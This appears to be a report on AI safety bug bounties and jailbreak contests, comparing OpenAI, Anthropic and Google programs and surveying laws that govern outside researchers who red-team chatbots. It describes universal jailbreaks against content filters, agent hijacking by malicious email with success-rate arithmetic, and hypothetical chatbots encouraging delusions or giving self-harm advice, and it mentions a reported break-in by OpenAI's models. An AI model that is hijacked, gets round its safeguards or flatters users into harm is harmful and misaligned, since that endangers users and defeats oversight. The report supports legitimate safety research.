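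The developer also gets private notice of the bug. A researcher could instead publish it to build a reputation or sell it to someone who wants to use it, and a reward makes a private report more attractive than either. Private notice is worth more the longer the bug would otherwise stay hidden, and AI is probably shortening that time. If someone else will find the bug within a month, the developer has bought a few weeks' head start, so it should care more about how quickly the researcher reports and less about how long the researcher stays quiet.

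Researchers can also infer from prices what the developer considers important. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 (*Security on the path to AGI*). In November 2026, it raised the maximum again, to $172,000 including bonuses for well-written reports and for regular contributors (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The base reward is now up to $30,000 for a critical bug in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. OpenAI pays extra for a reliable demonstration because it helps engineers isolate and fix the bug.

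Searching usually becomes less productive as people find the easy bugs. Suppose a product has 100 bugs, and every thousand hours of searching finds a fifth of those that remain. The first thousand hours finds 20 bugs and the fifth thousand finds about eight, so each bug takes nearly two and a half times as much work. To keep people interested, the developer has to raise its bounties or offer something new to search. OpenAI has done both, and its November changes include separate bonus pools for newly launched features. A bug is also worth more to an attacker when the product has more users, so higher bounties don't prove that OpenAI's software has become harder to break.

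### Many searchers, few winners

A bounty can attract a lot of work from people who win nothing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The first offered a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 invited participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for one, and none succeeded.

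Anthropic then opened an improved version, with eight questions, to the public for a week. It announced prizes on the third day. The filters held for the first five days, but on the last two, four participants got past them on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total. The 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours on the task, so the prizes came to roughly $15 per hour, and 335 participants received nothing.

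The two tests do not show that a larger crowd finds more jailbreaks, because the filters, the questions and the rules all changed between them. The public version also scored answers automatically, which gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would have. The first test was still useful without a winner, because thousands of hours of failed attempts are some evidence that a safeguard works, provided the developer publishes the hours spent as well as the result.

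### The cost of reading reports

Staff have to read every submission, including the invalid ones. Suppose a program receives 100 reports, each report takes half an hour to check, and 25 are valid. The staff spend two hours for every valid report. If AI tools then let people submit another 400 reports that look plausible but are wrong, the staff spend ten hours for every valid report, and the people who sent valid reports wait longer for an answer.

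Until May, when Anthropic moved vulnerability reports into its bug bounty, its disclosure policy required each report to include a working demonstration (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could close reports generated by automated scanners or AI if they were false or merely theoretical. The policy sensibly did not ban the use of AI, which does not make a report wrong. Anthropic's own models have found thousands of real bugs. The problem is people who submit a model's output without checking it.

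Small payments can attract an overwhelming number of reports, even when the reports are technically correct, as the $50 awards at DEF CON did. A developer can limit the work by setting the questions in advance and having a model grade the answers, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's automatic grader refused to judge about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic later estimated that rerunning it with corrections would have changed 0.26% of the results. That error rate is low, but the grader only had to compare each answer with one from a model that had no safeguards. There is no similar reference answer for a conversation in which a chatbot gradually encourages a delusion.

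### The programs AI developers run

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could do real harm without being security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Most of its scope concerns agents that a stranger's text can hijack, that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or that do something else likely to cause material harm. It also pays for reports of leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and of ways around account bans. Like most vendors that mention jailbreaks, OpenAI excludes them, such as getting a model to use rude language or to repeat what a search engine would easily find. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum reward at $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear recommendations for fixing it.

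OpenAI pays for the most dangerous jailbreaks through private programs. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The following April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for one that worked on five biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned these occasional rounds into an ongoing program and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA).

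Anthropic's rewards for universal jailbreaks have also risen. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 in August 2024, and its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 in May 2025. By June 2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic, too, requires an application and an NDA. In July 2026 it began taking reports through HackerOne of jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities, but its announcement did not mention payment.

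| Program | What it mainly pays for | Highest reward | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Security vulnerabilities | $172,000 with bonuses | Pogorelec |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on set biology questions | $50,000 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Universal jailbreaks on set biology questions | $35,000 | *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* |
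| Google's AI bounty | Harmful agent actions, data leaks, theft of models | $20,000 | *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful agent actions and other abuse | $7,500 | SecurityWeek |

Google pays more for a flaw in an important product such as Search than for the same flaw in a minor one, and it does not pay for hallucinations or for getting a model to break its content rules. Other developers offered less in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compared seven of them. Meta paid only for privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data. The institute listed no comparable program at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

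OpenAI's top security reward is about 23 times the top reward in its Safety Bug Bounty. A serious agent hijack might also qualify as a security vulnerability, and OpenAI moves reports between the two programs, so the gap doesn't show how much worse it considers a stolen database than a hijacked agent. But the gap does give skilled researchers a clear financial reason to spend their time on conventional bugs.

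### The 50% rule

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for an agent hijack only if it works at least 50% of the time. The rule keeps staff from having to deal with flukes and is easy for researchers to understand, but it also rejects some dangerous attacks. If a malicious email hijacks one agent in ten, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 people can expect about 100 successes. An attacker targeting one person could send ten versions and, if each has an independent one-in-ten chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one will work.

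A developer could check such an attack quickly. If it works 10% of the time, 29 tries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The threshold is also less exact than it looks. If OpenAI ran each reported attack ten times and required five successes, an attack that works half the time would fail the test 38% of the time, and one that works 60% of the time would fail about 17% of the time. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many times the company runs each attack. Under a fairer rule, OpenAI would ask the researcher for a complete log and an estimated success rate, then weigh that rate against the harm each success would cause.

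OpenAI applies the 50% figure only to hijacks by outsiders. For other reports, the program rules quoted in the forum post leave some room for rare behavior by accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

### A psychologist's report

Suppose a psychologist writes the opening messages of 3,000 chatbot conversations in the voice of people with delusions, without using a jailbreak. In three conversations, the chatbot agrees that the neighbors are broadcasting the user's thoughts and advises the user to stop taking medication. The psychologist keeps every transcript, including the 2,997 in which the chatbot behaved well.

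If the chatbot is OpenAI's, the Security Bug Bounty does not apply because nobody has breached a system, nor does the Bio Bounty, because the conversations are unrelated to its set questions. The behavior also falls outside the Safety Bug Bounty's listed categories, which concern agents, confidential information and accounts.

Another clause in the Safety Bug Bounty might help. OpenAI may pay, case by case, for flaws that create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The psychologist can probably show the path to harm. Proposing a remedy is harder, because an outsider cannot see how the model was trained, and "train it to agree less" is hardly a discrete step. The psychologist's best chance would be to run the same conversations on an earlier version. If the older model never gave such advice, returning to it would be a specific remedy, like OpenAI's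 withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. If every version behaves the same way, the report will probably earn nothing.

Until May 2026, Anthropic's vulnerability policy excluded "content issues with model prompts and responses." It welcomed reports of safety concerns by email but did not mention paying for them. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty would not cover them either. Google accepts other abuse issues at its discretion, but it excludes content that breaks its rules, so payment would be unlikely. As of July 2025, Meta's bounty covered only privacy and security.

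Only one of these programs has a clause under which the psychologist might plausibly be paid, and the amount would be uncertain. If reading each conversation took two minutes, the study would have taken 100 hours, so a $250 reward would come to $2.50 an hour. Even a one-in-ten chance at the full $7,500 would be worth an average of only $7.50 an hour. The bounty would therefore give a psychologist little reason to do the work, though a journal article or concern for patients might.

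### Six rewards and a $250 average

The forum post argues that these programs are too narrow and secretive. Its author reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded six vulnerabilities since starting in July 2025, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250. That was also the minimum payment, so every payment in those months must have been $250.

How bad the total of six paid reports looks depends on when the program began. OpenAI announced the public program on March 25, 2026. If it began in July 2025, perhaps in an earlier or private phase, OpenAI paid for about one report every two months. If all six reports came after the public launch, the rate was at least two a month. Both rates are much lower than that of OpenAI's first bounty, which collected 14 security bugs in about a day.

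The author thinks OpenAI most likely paid only six rewards because its systems were already fairly robust. But few people may have known about the program, or OpenAI may have interpreted the rules narrowly to save money. The published figures do not show how many valid reports OpenAI rejected or why, so they cannot settle the question. Six rewards from ten submissions would suggest that hardly anyone took part, whereas six from 2,000 would suggest either many poor reports or very strict judges. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing the number of submissions and the reasons for rejection, with dangerous details removed. The author also asks for real examples of accepted and rejected reports, so that researchers do not waste time on flaws that will not qualify.

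The post's complaints about OpenAI's biology program are partly out of date. It criticized the $25,000 reward and the testing period of about three months. In July, OpenAI doubled the reward and made the program ongoing, but it kept the application and the NDA. The author wants a way in for capable people without a record in the field, such as a test environment where applicants could show what they can do.

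### Why developers keep the scope narrow

OpenAI's first bounty, opened in 2023, excluded all model safety problems. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports OpenAI's explanation that these are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and take extensive specialist research to investigate. OpenAI asked people to report them through a separate form. Its later Safety Bug Bounty does cover some safety problems, but OpenAI still looks for ones with a discrete fix.

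A universal jailbreak fits this requirement better than sycophancy does. In its account of the safeguards for its more capable models, Anthropic explains that it can respond to a new jailbreak by generating similar examples and training a new filter on them. The jailbreak bounty tests one safeguard against a clear standard, and Anthropic has a known way to use the result. Anthropic also said it limited its May 2025 round to invited researchers so it could give them timely feedback. This reasonably answers the complaint about entry requirements, since a long queue in an open program may discourage good researchers more than an application form does.

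These are good reasons not to promise a fixed price for every bad answer, but weaker reasons to pay nothing for a well-documented pattern, because a developer needs to know about a serious harm even if the repair will take a year. Anthropic's draft severity scale already lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's rating if it has no quick fix. By contrast, a flaw without a discrete fix may not qualify at all under OpenAI's case-by-case clause.

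### Whether an NDA buys silence

In the April 2026 round of OpenAI's biology program, the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Keeping the prompts and answers secret is easy to defend when they concern biological weapons.

The agreement also covers findings and communications, which prevents participants from discussing them publicly. A participant could not announce that they had got through four of the five questions, or that they believed OpenAI had wrongly refused to pay or had taken months to fix the problem. Every participant signs, so the people who win nothing are bound too. The restriction could also leave other developers exposed. If the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model, a participant would need OpenAI's permission to share the prompt with that competitor.

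OpenAI treats ordinary security bugs differently, publishing confirmed vulnerabilities that have received an identifier and crediting the reporter on request. Under its vulnerability policy before the move to the bounty program, Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish and asked only to coordinate the timing, although researchers had to wait for written notice. It also promised never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Anthropic was even more open about its public jailbreak contest. Within about two weeks of the contest's start, it had published the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number who succeeded, and named the winners.

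Confidentiality reduces risk as well as sparing a developer embarrassment. Under Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for how easily an attacker could find it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. This reflects the risk fairly, but if a developer based rewards on the score, a researcher who kept a jailbreak confidential could earn less than one who reported a jailbreak already circulating online. Anthropic has not announced any link between rewards and the score, and a developer that wants to link them should leave this part of the score out.

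An NDA can only partly suppress bad news. It does not bind anyone who finds the same flaw outside the program, and a researcher who values publication can decline to join. The best compromise would keep the prompts and dangerous answers confidential but let participants disclose whether they succeeded, how the developer responded and how long the fix took. It would also let them warn other affected developers. OpenAI could go further and publish totals for each round, as Anthropic did for its contest.

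### Grants and public prizes

A deeper problem with bounties for behavioral flaws is that they pay researchers only for finding failures. The psychologist is paid, if at all, for the three bad conversations and has no financial reason to report the 2,997 good ones. Another researcher who ran the same test and found no failures would earn nothing, although a clinic choosing a chatbot would want to know both results.

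A grant can pay for a measurement whatever it shows. It can also cover the psychologist's time and the cost of testing several developers' models, which would let readers compare products. But funders have to choose projects before knowing the results. By March 2025, OpenAI's cybersecurity grant program had reviewed more than 1,000 applications and funded 28 projects, fewer than 3%. A researcher who finds a flaw by chance during ordinary work also cannot wait for the next round of applications.

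Public prizes suit that researcher better. Organizers could award a prize for the best evidence of a harmful pattern and publish the rules, the results and the number of entries. The DEF CON trial worked much like this, although judging the reports took a lot of work. Most entrants would go unpaid, as in Anthropic's contest, and that deters people more when an entry takes 100 hours than when it takes an evening.

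For a flaw like the one the psychologist found, it would be sensible to pay a small, quick reward for a credible lead, then award a grant to measure how common the behavior is. Developers could provide the money but let an independent funder choose the recipients, since a company that selects the research can avoid the subjects it finds most awkward. The funder could also require researchers to publish their methods and results, whether or not they found a flaw.

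## What the law allows an outside researcher to do

A researcher willing to work without pay may still fear a lawsuit or prosecution. Anyone can test a photo viewer on a computer they own, but a chatbot test usually runs on the developer's servers, through an account with terms of use. This gives the developer more say over whether the test is lawful.

Four bodies of law matter most, and a test that is allowed under three of them may still violate the fourth. Anti-hacking law makes it a crime to get into someone else's computer without permission, and in the United States it also lets the owner sue. Copyright law forbids breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Contract law lets a developer enforce its terms. Laws on sexual images of children make it a crime even to possess them.

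### Permission and purpose

Authorization is permission from whoever controls a computer to use all or part of it. A researcher acts in good faith if they are trying to find or correct flaws, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make people safer. Either can exist without the other. An employee whose job lets them open customer records is authorized to do so, but is not acting in good faith if they sell those records. A student who guesses a hospital's password to warn the hospital acts in good faith without authorization.

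Anti-hacking statutes usually depend on authorization, so a student who lacks it may be guilty of hacking while an employee who has it is not, although the employee may have broken other laws. Good faith helps a researcher only where a legislature, a prosecutor or a judge has given it some weight. A developer can remove much of the legal risk by granting permission in advance through its disclosure policy.

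### Van Buren and the open gate

The main US anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. The act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet. A company that suffers a loss can also sue, but usually only if the loss reaches $5,000 within a year.

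For years, courts disagreed about whether people with a valid login violated the CFAA by breaking the rules for using it. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, accepted money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was permitted to use only for police work. The Court decided by six votes to three that he had not violated the CFAA. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as a folder they may not access, but not by using parts they may access for a forbidden purpose. She described this as a "gates-up-or-down" test. She also noted that the government's broader reading would criminalize reading the news on a work computer against company rules.

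The ruling helps people who test a model's behavior. An account holder who types a forbidden question is using a service the developer has opened to account holders, and a harmful answer does not come from a closed area. The ruling is less helpful to someone testing the hijacked mail agent. A researcher who makes the agent forward mail from their own test mailbox stays within the open area, but one who makes it forward a stranger's mail obtains information that was off limits.

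In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether a contract can make access unauthorized under the CFAA or whether only a technical barrier can. Lower courts have given partial answers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which violated the sites' terms. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that breaking those terms would not violate the CFAA. This is probably the closest precedent for testing a chatbot's behavior, but other courts do not have to follow it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had no authorization after Facebook told it in writing to stay away. That decision came before *Van Buren*, but a researcher who returns after a ban is still in a weaker position than one whose account is in good standing.

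### Instructions to prosecutors

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. They must design the work to avoid harming individuals or the public, and use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of the kind of device or service they tested, or of its users. Someone who looks for bugs to extort money from a system's owner does not qualify.

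The psychologist who tested a chatbot with 3,000 simulated conversations would meet most of this definition. The tests harmed nobody, and the results could protect patients. But the definition covers only research into security flaws and vulnerabilities, and a chatbot encouraging a delusion is hard to describe as either. The psychologist could rely instead on another part of the policy, under which breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself to justify federal charges. The department gave the example of people who create fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites.

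The department has shown some interest in closing this gap. In April 2024 its computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of research into whether AI systems are trustworthy and safe. Later that year, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, reported that the department was exploring protections under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws.

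The Justice Department's charging policy only tells the government's lawyers which cases to bring, so it cannot stop a private lawsuit. The CFAA itself includes a right to sue. A developer doesn't need a prosecutor's agreement to use it, and a judge would apply the statute, not the policy. State prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer crime laws, can ignore the policy too. The department can also withdraw it at any time. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a review from disclose.io, a project that encourages organizations to publish disclosure policies, points out that the charging policy expressly creates no right "enforceable at law", even against the department.

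### Digital locks and section 1201

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Niels Ferguson feared in 2001, added section 1201 to US copyright law. The section forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Decrypting a protected film is the standard example. A person can break this rule without copying anything unlawfully, because circumvention is itself the offense.

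Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, may grant temporary exemptions. Applicants must show that the ban is hurting lawful uses of a particular kind of work, or is likely to in the next three years. There were two exemptions in 2000, and in 2024 the Office recommended more than two dozen. One of them covers good-faith security research, but it doesn't protect researchers from other laws such as the CFAA.

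In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked for a new exemption so that researchers could study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for legal protection for security research, wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. A group of academics supported them and suggested calling the work "trustworthiness" research. The opponents included organizations that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They worried that, as manufacturers put AI into televisions and disc players, an exemption for studying AI could become permission to break that protection.

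The head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the request for an exemption. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she accepted that the research was important and that it probably did not infringe copyright. But the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over access. With or without section 1201, a company could close an account, change a model during a test or hide which model was answering, so an exemption would not have solved these problems.

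Perlmutter also doubted that the researchers were breaking any digital locks. She considered three kinds of conduct:

| What a researcher might do | Why section 1201 probably did not apply |
|---|---|
| Open a new account after a suspension, or use a colleague's | The login is valid, and most federal trial courts to consider the question have held that using a valid login is not circumvention |
| Work around a limit on the number of requests | The limit requires users to hold back and does not ask them for anything like a key; waiting between requests is closer to compliance |
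| Use jailbreak prompts | The system processes them like other prompts, and countless ordinary prompts get through without any key |

Perlmutter noted that section 1201 could, however, apply to breaking into the login system. She added that her finding on new accounts was "not an approval of this conduct."

The Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions disagreed with the refusal and supported an AI exemption similar to the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024). Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, explained that the agency looks at policy more broadly, while the Office has to follow the terms of section 1201. The Librarian accepted Perlmutter's advice in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), which took effect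 on October 28, 2024.

### A refusal that researchers welcomed

Geiger and Chopra described the reasoning behind the refusal as good news. The Hacking Policy Council had asked the Office to confirm that common techniques do not violate section 1201, and they read the decision as confirming this for using jailbreak prompts, opening new accounts and getting around request limits. A researcher threatened with legal action under section 1201 could now cite the Office's analysis in reply. They added that the decision was not an exemption. Other techniques, such as breaking encryption to study a flaw unrelated to security, could still be illegal, and the CFAA still applied.

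HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* put more weight on the lack of evidence that section 1201 had deterred research. This reading gives supporters more reason to try again, because they could bring better evidence of deterrence. Such evidence would not help if section 1201 does not apply to the research.

Perlmutter's text supports both readings. She repeatedly limited her conclusions to the record before her, which she called thin in places, and a court with more facts could decide differently. But her reasoning about jailbreak prompts depends on how they work, not on how many witnesses came forward, so Geiger and Chopra's reading seems sound for the ordinary case of a researcher typing into a chatbot.

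Researchers who ask for an exemption again will have to argue that section 1201 would otherwise forbid their work. If they argue this well, they weaken the statement that now protects them. A narrower request would avoid this problem by covering only techniques that clearly involve a lock, such as decrypting the software in a device that contains an AI model. In 2024, Perlmutter noticed that the supporters had given no examples of such research.

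The next round of exemption requests is already under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office issued a notice on October 28, 2026 that sorted requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. The Office's overview describes only one class, computer programs for repair, so it is unclear from the overview whether AI research is among the other nine. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22, 2027.

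The Office also intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition and needs a fresh hearing. Security researchers would therefore keep their exemption until October 2030. Renewing an exemption is much easier than winning a new one. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*, Weinberg describes asking to renew an exemption that lets people use other companies' materials in their 3D printers. Nobody objected, and the Office agreed to recommend renewal. If AI researchers won an exemption, they could probably keep it with a short petition every three years.

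### The contract behind the account

The simplest claim against a researcher is that they broke the terms they accepted when they opened an account. These terms often forbid users from bypassing safeguards, sending automated requests or asking for certain kinds of content. Good intentions are not normally a defense to breach of contract, and an exemption from section 1201 would not change that. A lawyer for opponents of an exemption correctly told the Copyright Office that it "can't immunize researchers" from contract liability.

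A developer that sues a researcher for breach of contract can normally recover damages only for a loss that the breach caused. If 3,000 forbidden prompts cost the developer a cent each to answer, the direct loss is $30, and the researcher may already have paid for the service. The developer would lose more if customers read the published findings and left.

The social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the site and reported on hate speech there. X claimed breach of contract, among other things, and sought compensation for advertisers it had lost. In March 2024 a federal judge in California, Charles Breyer, dismissed the case. He concluded that X was trying to punish the nonprofit for its speech and could not use a contract claim to recover losses that the speech had caused. X appealed. The ruling should encourage AI researchers,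 but the nonprofit still had to pay for lawyers, and a graduate student in its position might have withdrawn the report instead. A developer can also, at almost no cost, close a researcher's account without going to court.

### Material that is illegal to possess

Good faith offers the least protection to someone testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess such an image, including a computer-generated one that looks like a photograph of a real child. Prosecutors must prove that the person knew what the material was, so this is not quite strict liability, though people sometimes call it that. They do not have to prove a bad motive, and a wish to make the model safer is no excuse.

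Federal law has a narrow defense for people who come across this material. It applies to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. A researcher could not rely on this defense to run a study. If a model produced an illegal image in one of every 1,000 tries, 3,000 tries would have about a 58% chance of producing at least three, which is too many for the defense to apply. The defense also covers only possession, so it might not help someone who deliberately prompted the model to create the images.

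This conflicts with the advice to collect systematic evidence and keep complete records, because keeping the log could be a crime and sending it to the developer could be another. FLARE-AI's form therefore screens for such material first. An outsider who comes across the problem by accident should stop testing and follow the authorities' instructions.

A person's reasons matter somewhat more under British law. Someone who possesses such an image has a defense if they can prove a legitimate reason for having it. This defense does not cover making an image, and courts have interpreted "making" to include downloading. In November 2025 the British government proposed a testing defense in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorize AI developers and child protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to check whether models can produce these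 images. This is a sensible approach because it restricts the material to a few organizations with strong safeguards, but it would not protect outsiders who ran the same test without approval.

### State laws aimed at developers

US states have begun to regulate advanced AI but have not yet protected the people who test it. The disclose.io review, dated August 2026, examined ten bills in seven states, four of which had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers to take steps such as publishing safety plans, assessing the risk of catastrophe and reporting incidents. None makes researchers liable or provides a safe harbor for good-faith research.

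Connecticut came closest to an exception for authorized testing. An intrusion counts as a cyberattack there only if it damages data or a system or makes them unavailable, and the access is "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", so a security tester working with the owner's permission is not carrying out a cyberattack. A Michigan bill, by contrast, refers to any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not mention the owner's consent.

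These definitions determine which dangers a developer must plan for. Connecticut's wording therefore gives a developer less reason to treat an authorized test as an attack, but does not forbid doing so. disclose.io wants lawmakers to add a sentence clarifying that developers need not refuse, restrict or monitor good-faith research on systems the user is authorized to test. A developer's lawyers could cite that sentence if an auditor asked why the model answers such requests, but it would not force the developer to allow anything.

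In its review, disclose.io argues that the bills could indirectly make research harder, because a developer that must guard against catastrophic cyberattacks may block more requests that look like hacking, including those from people defending their own systems. It acknowledges that this is an inference. Developers were already blocking such requests before the bills existed. When the AI platform Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, safeguards on commercial models blocked its first attempts at analysis, so its staff used an open-weight model on their own servers.

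The review mainly covers people who use a model to test other systems, so it has limited relevance to tests of the model itself. A person who asks a chatbot 3,000 questions about self-harm has not impaired any data or system, and would fall outside Connecticut's definition even without permission. California's law is more directly useful to outside researchers because it requires the state to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, though few behavioral flaws will be severe enough to qualify.

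Congress could override these state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. It also does not protect security research.

### Belgium, Portugal and the word "vulnerability"

Some countries have gone further than the United States and protected security researchers in their criminal law. Belgium has allowed people to look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission since 2023, and kept the rule in a new cybersecurity law in 2024. Researchers must not intend to cause harm or commit fraud, and must do no more than is necessary and proportionate. They must send the organization and the national cybersecurity center a first notice within 24 hours of finding the vulnerability and a full report within 72 hours. They may not publish the details without the center's agreement.

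Portugal added a similar protection to its cybercrime law in December 2025. The researcher's only purpose must be to find vulnerabilities that they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They may not seek any financial gain beyond normal professional pay, and must report immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center. The law rules out some methods, including phishing, stealing passwords and overloading a system. Within ten days of the fix, the researcher must delete any data they obtained.

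Both laws define the role of good faith, which makes them more dependable than the US charging policy. A researcher who meets the conditions has a defense under the statute and does not have to rely on a prosecutor deciding not to bring charges.

It is less clear that either law covers tests of a model's behavior. European Union cybersecurity law, on which both countries based their rules, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a "cyber threat" can exploit. The mail agent clearly has such a weakness. A chatbot that encourages delusions has no attacker, so it seems to fall outside the definition. But the EU's definition of a cyber threat includes any event that could harm a system's users, and a researcher could argue that a dangerous conversation may do that. This argument fits the wording, but a judge might find it strained in a law about network security.

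The Belgian conditions would also be awkward for behavioral research. If a test consists of 3,000 conversations, it is unclear whether the 24 hours start at the first bad answer or once the researcher has enough failures to show a pattern. The ban on publishing without official agreement also conflicts with fixed deadlines, and with the case for promptly telling users about flaws that secrecy cannot contain. Belgian and Portuguese law would not bind an American court, and many of the largest developers are American.

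Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and has long lacked a defense for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a statutory defense for experts who find and share vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. If Parliament uses "vulnerability" in its ordinary security sense, people who test for sycophancy or bias will have the same problem as in Belgium. A law that also covered safety or fairness flaws would avoid that problem.

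### Three thousand prompts about self-harm

Suppose a researcher in the United States opens an ordinary paid account with a chatbot and sends it 3,000 messages, posing as a user who wants advice on self-harm. The developer's terms forbid such requests. The researcher stays within the limit on requests, sees no other user's data and records every answer. In nine conversations, the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

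A CFAA prosecution would be unlikely. The login was valid, and under *Van Buren* the researcher used a part of the service that was open to them. Even if a court decided that a contract could make such access unauthorized, the Justice Department's policy advises against charges based only on a breach of the service's terms. The researcher should not rely on the policy's protection for security research, since bad advice about self-harm may not count as a security flaw.

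The developer could try a civil claim under the CFAA. If its staff spent 40 hours investigating the messages at $150 an hour, the cost would be $6,000, which is above the $5,000 minimum. But the developer would still have to prove unauthorized access. Barrett also described the losses that count under the act as technological harms, such as damaged files, and the researcher caused none. A claim under Section 1201 would be even weaker, because the researcher used a valid login and ordinary text.

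The researcher did breach the contract, and this is the developer's best claim. The damages would probably be small, for the reasons that applied to X's lawsuit, but the researcher might still have to hire a lawyer. Possessing the answers would not normally be a crime in the US, which has no general ban on owning text about self-harm. Britain makes it an offense to intentionally encourage someone to seriously harm themselves, so here the researcher's purpose does matter. Even so, the published report should leave out the dangerous details.

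Small changes to the test would change the legal risk. If the developer banned the researcher and ordered them in writing to stay away, opening a second account would probably still not violate section 1201, but the developer would have a much stronger CFAA claim under *Power Ventures*. If the researcher asked for sexual images of a child instead of text about self-harm, the other precautions would hardly matter.

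The researcher could reduce the risk by getting written permission before starting. Permission would settle whether the access was authorized under the CFAA and, if it covered the forbidden requests, would also settle the contract claim. The researcher could also test an open-weight model on their own computer, which would not risk an account or involve anyone else's server, although the model's license may still restrict some uses. But testing an open-weight model would not answer the original question if the chatbot people use is available only through the developer's servers.

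## Developers' promises not to punish researchers

Written permission would remove most of the legal risk in the self-harm test, but few researchers can negotiate permission before every experiment. A developer can instead publish a standing promise not to punish anyone who follows its rules. If the law is unclear or doesn't cover the research, a researcher without such a promise depends on the goodwill of the company that wrote the terms and controls the account.

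A legal safe harbor protects researchers only from legal action by the developer. Under a technical safe harbor, the developer promises not to close researchers' accounts or restrict their access because of good-faith research. People who test a hosted chatbot need both, since a developer that never sues anyone can still end a study by closing an account.

### Seven developers in early 2024

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed both promises after reviewing seven developers' policies. They found that the usual terms of service forbade testing for the most sensitive flaws, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The review is now mainly a historical record because it covered GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models of that period.

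| Developer | Legal safe harbor | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial: security and academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Partial: security only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Partial: security and privacy only | No | No | No |
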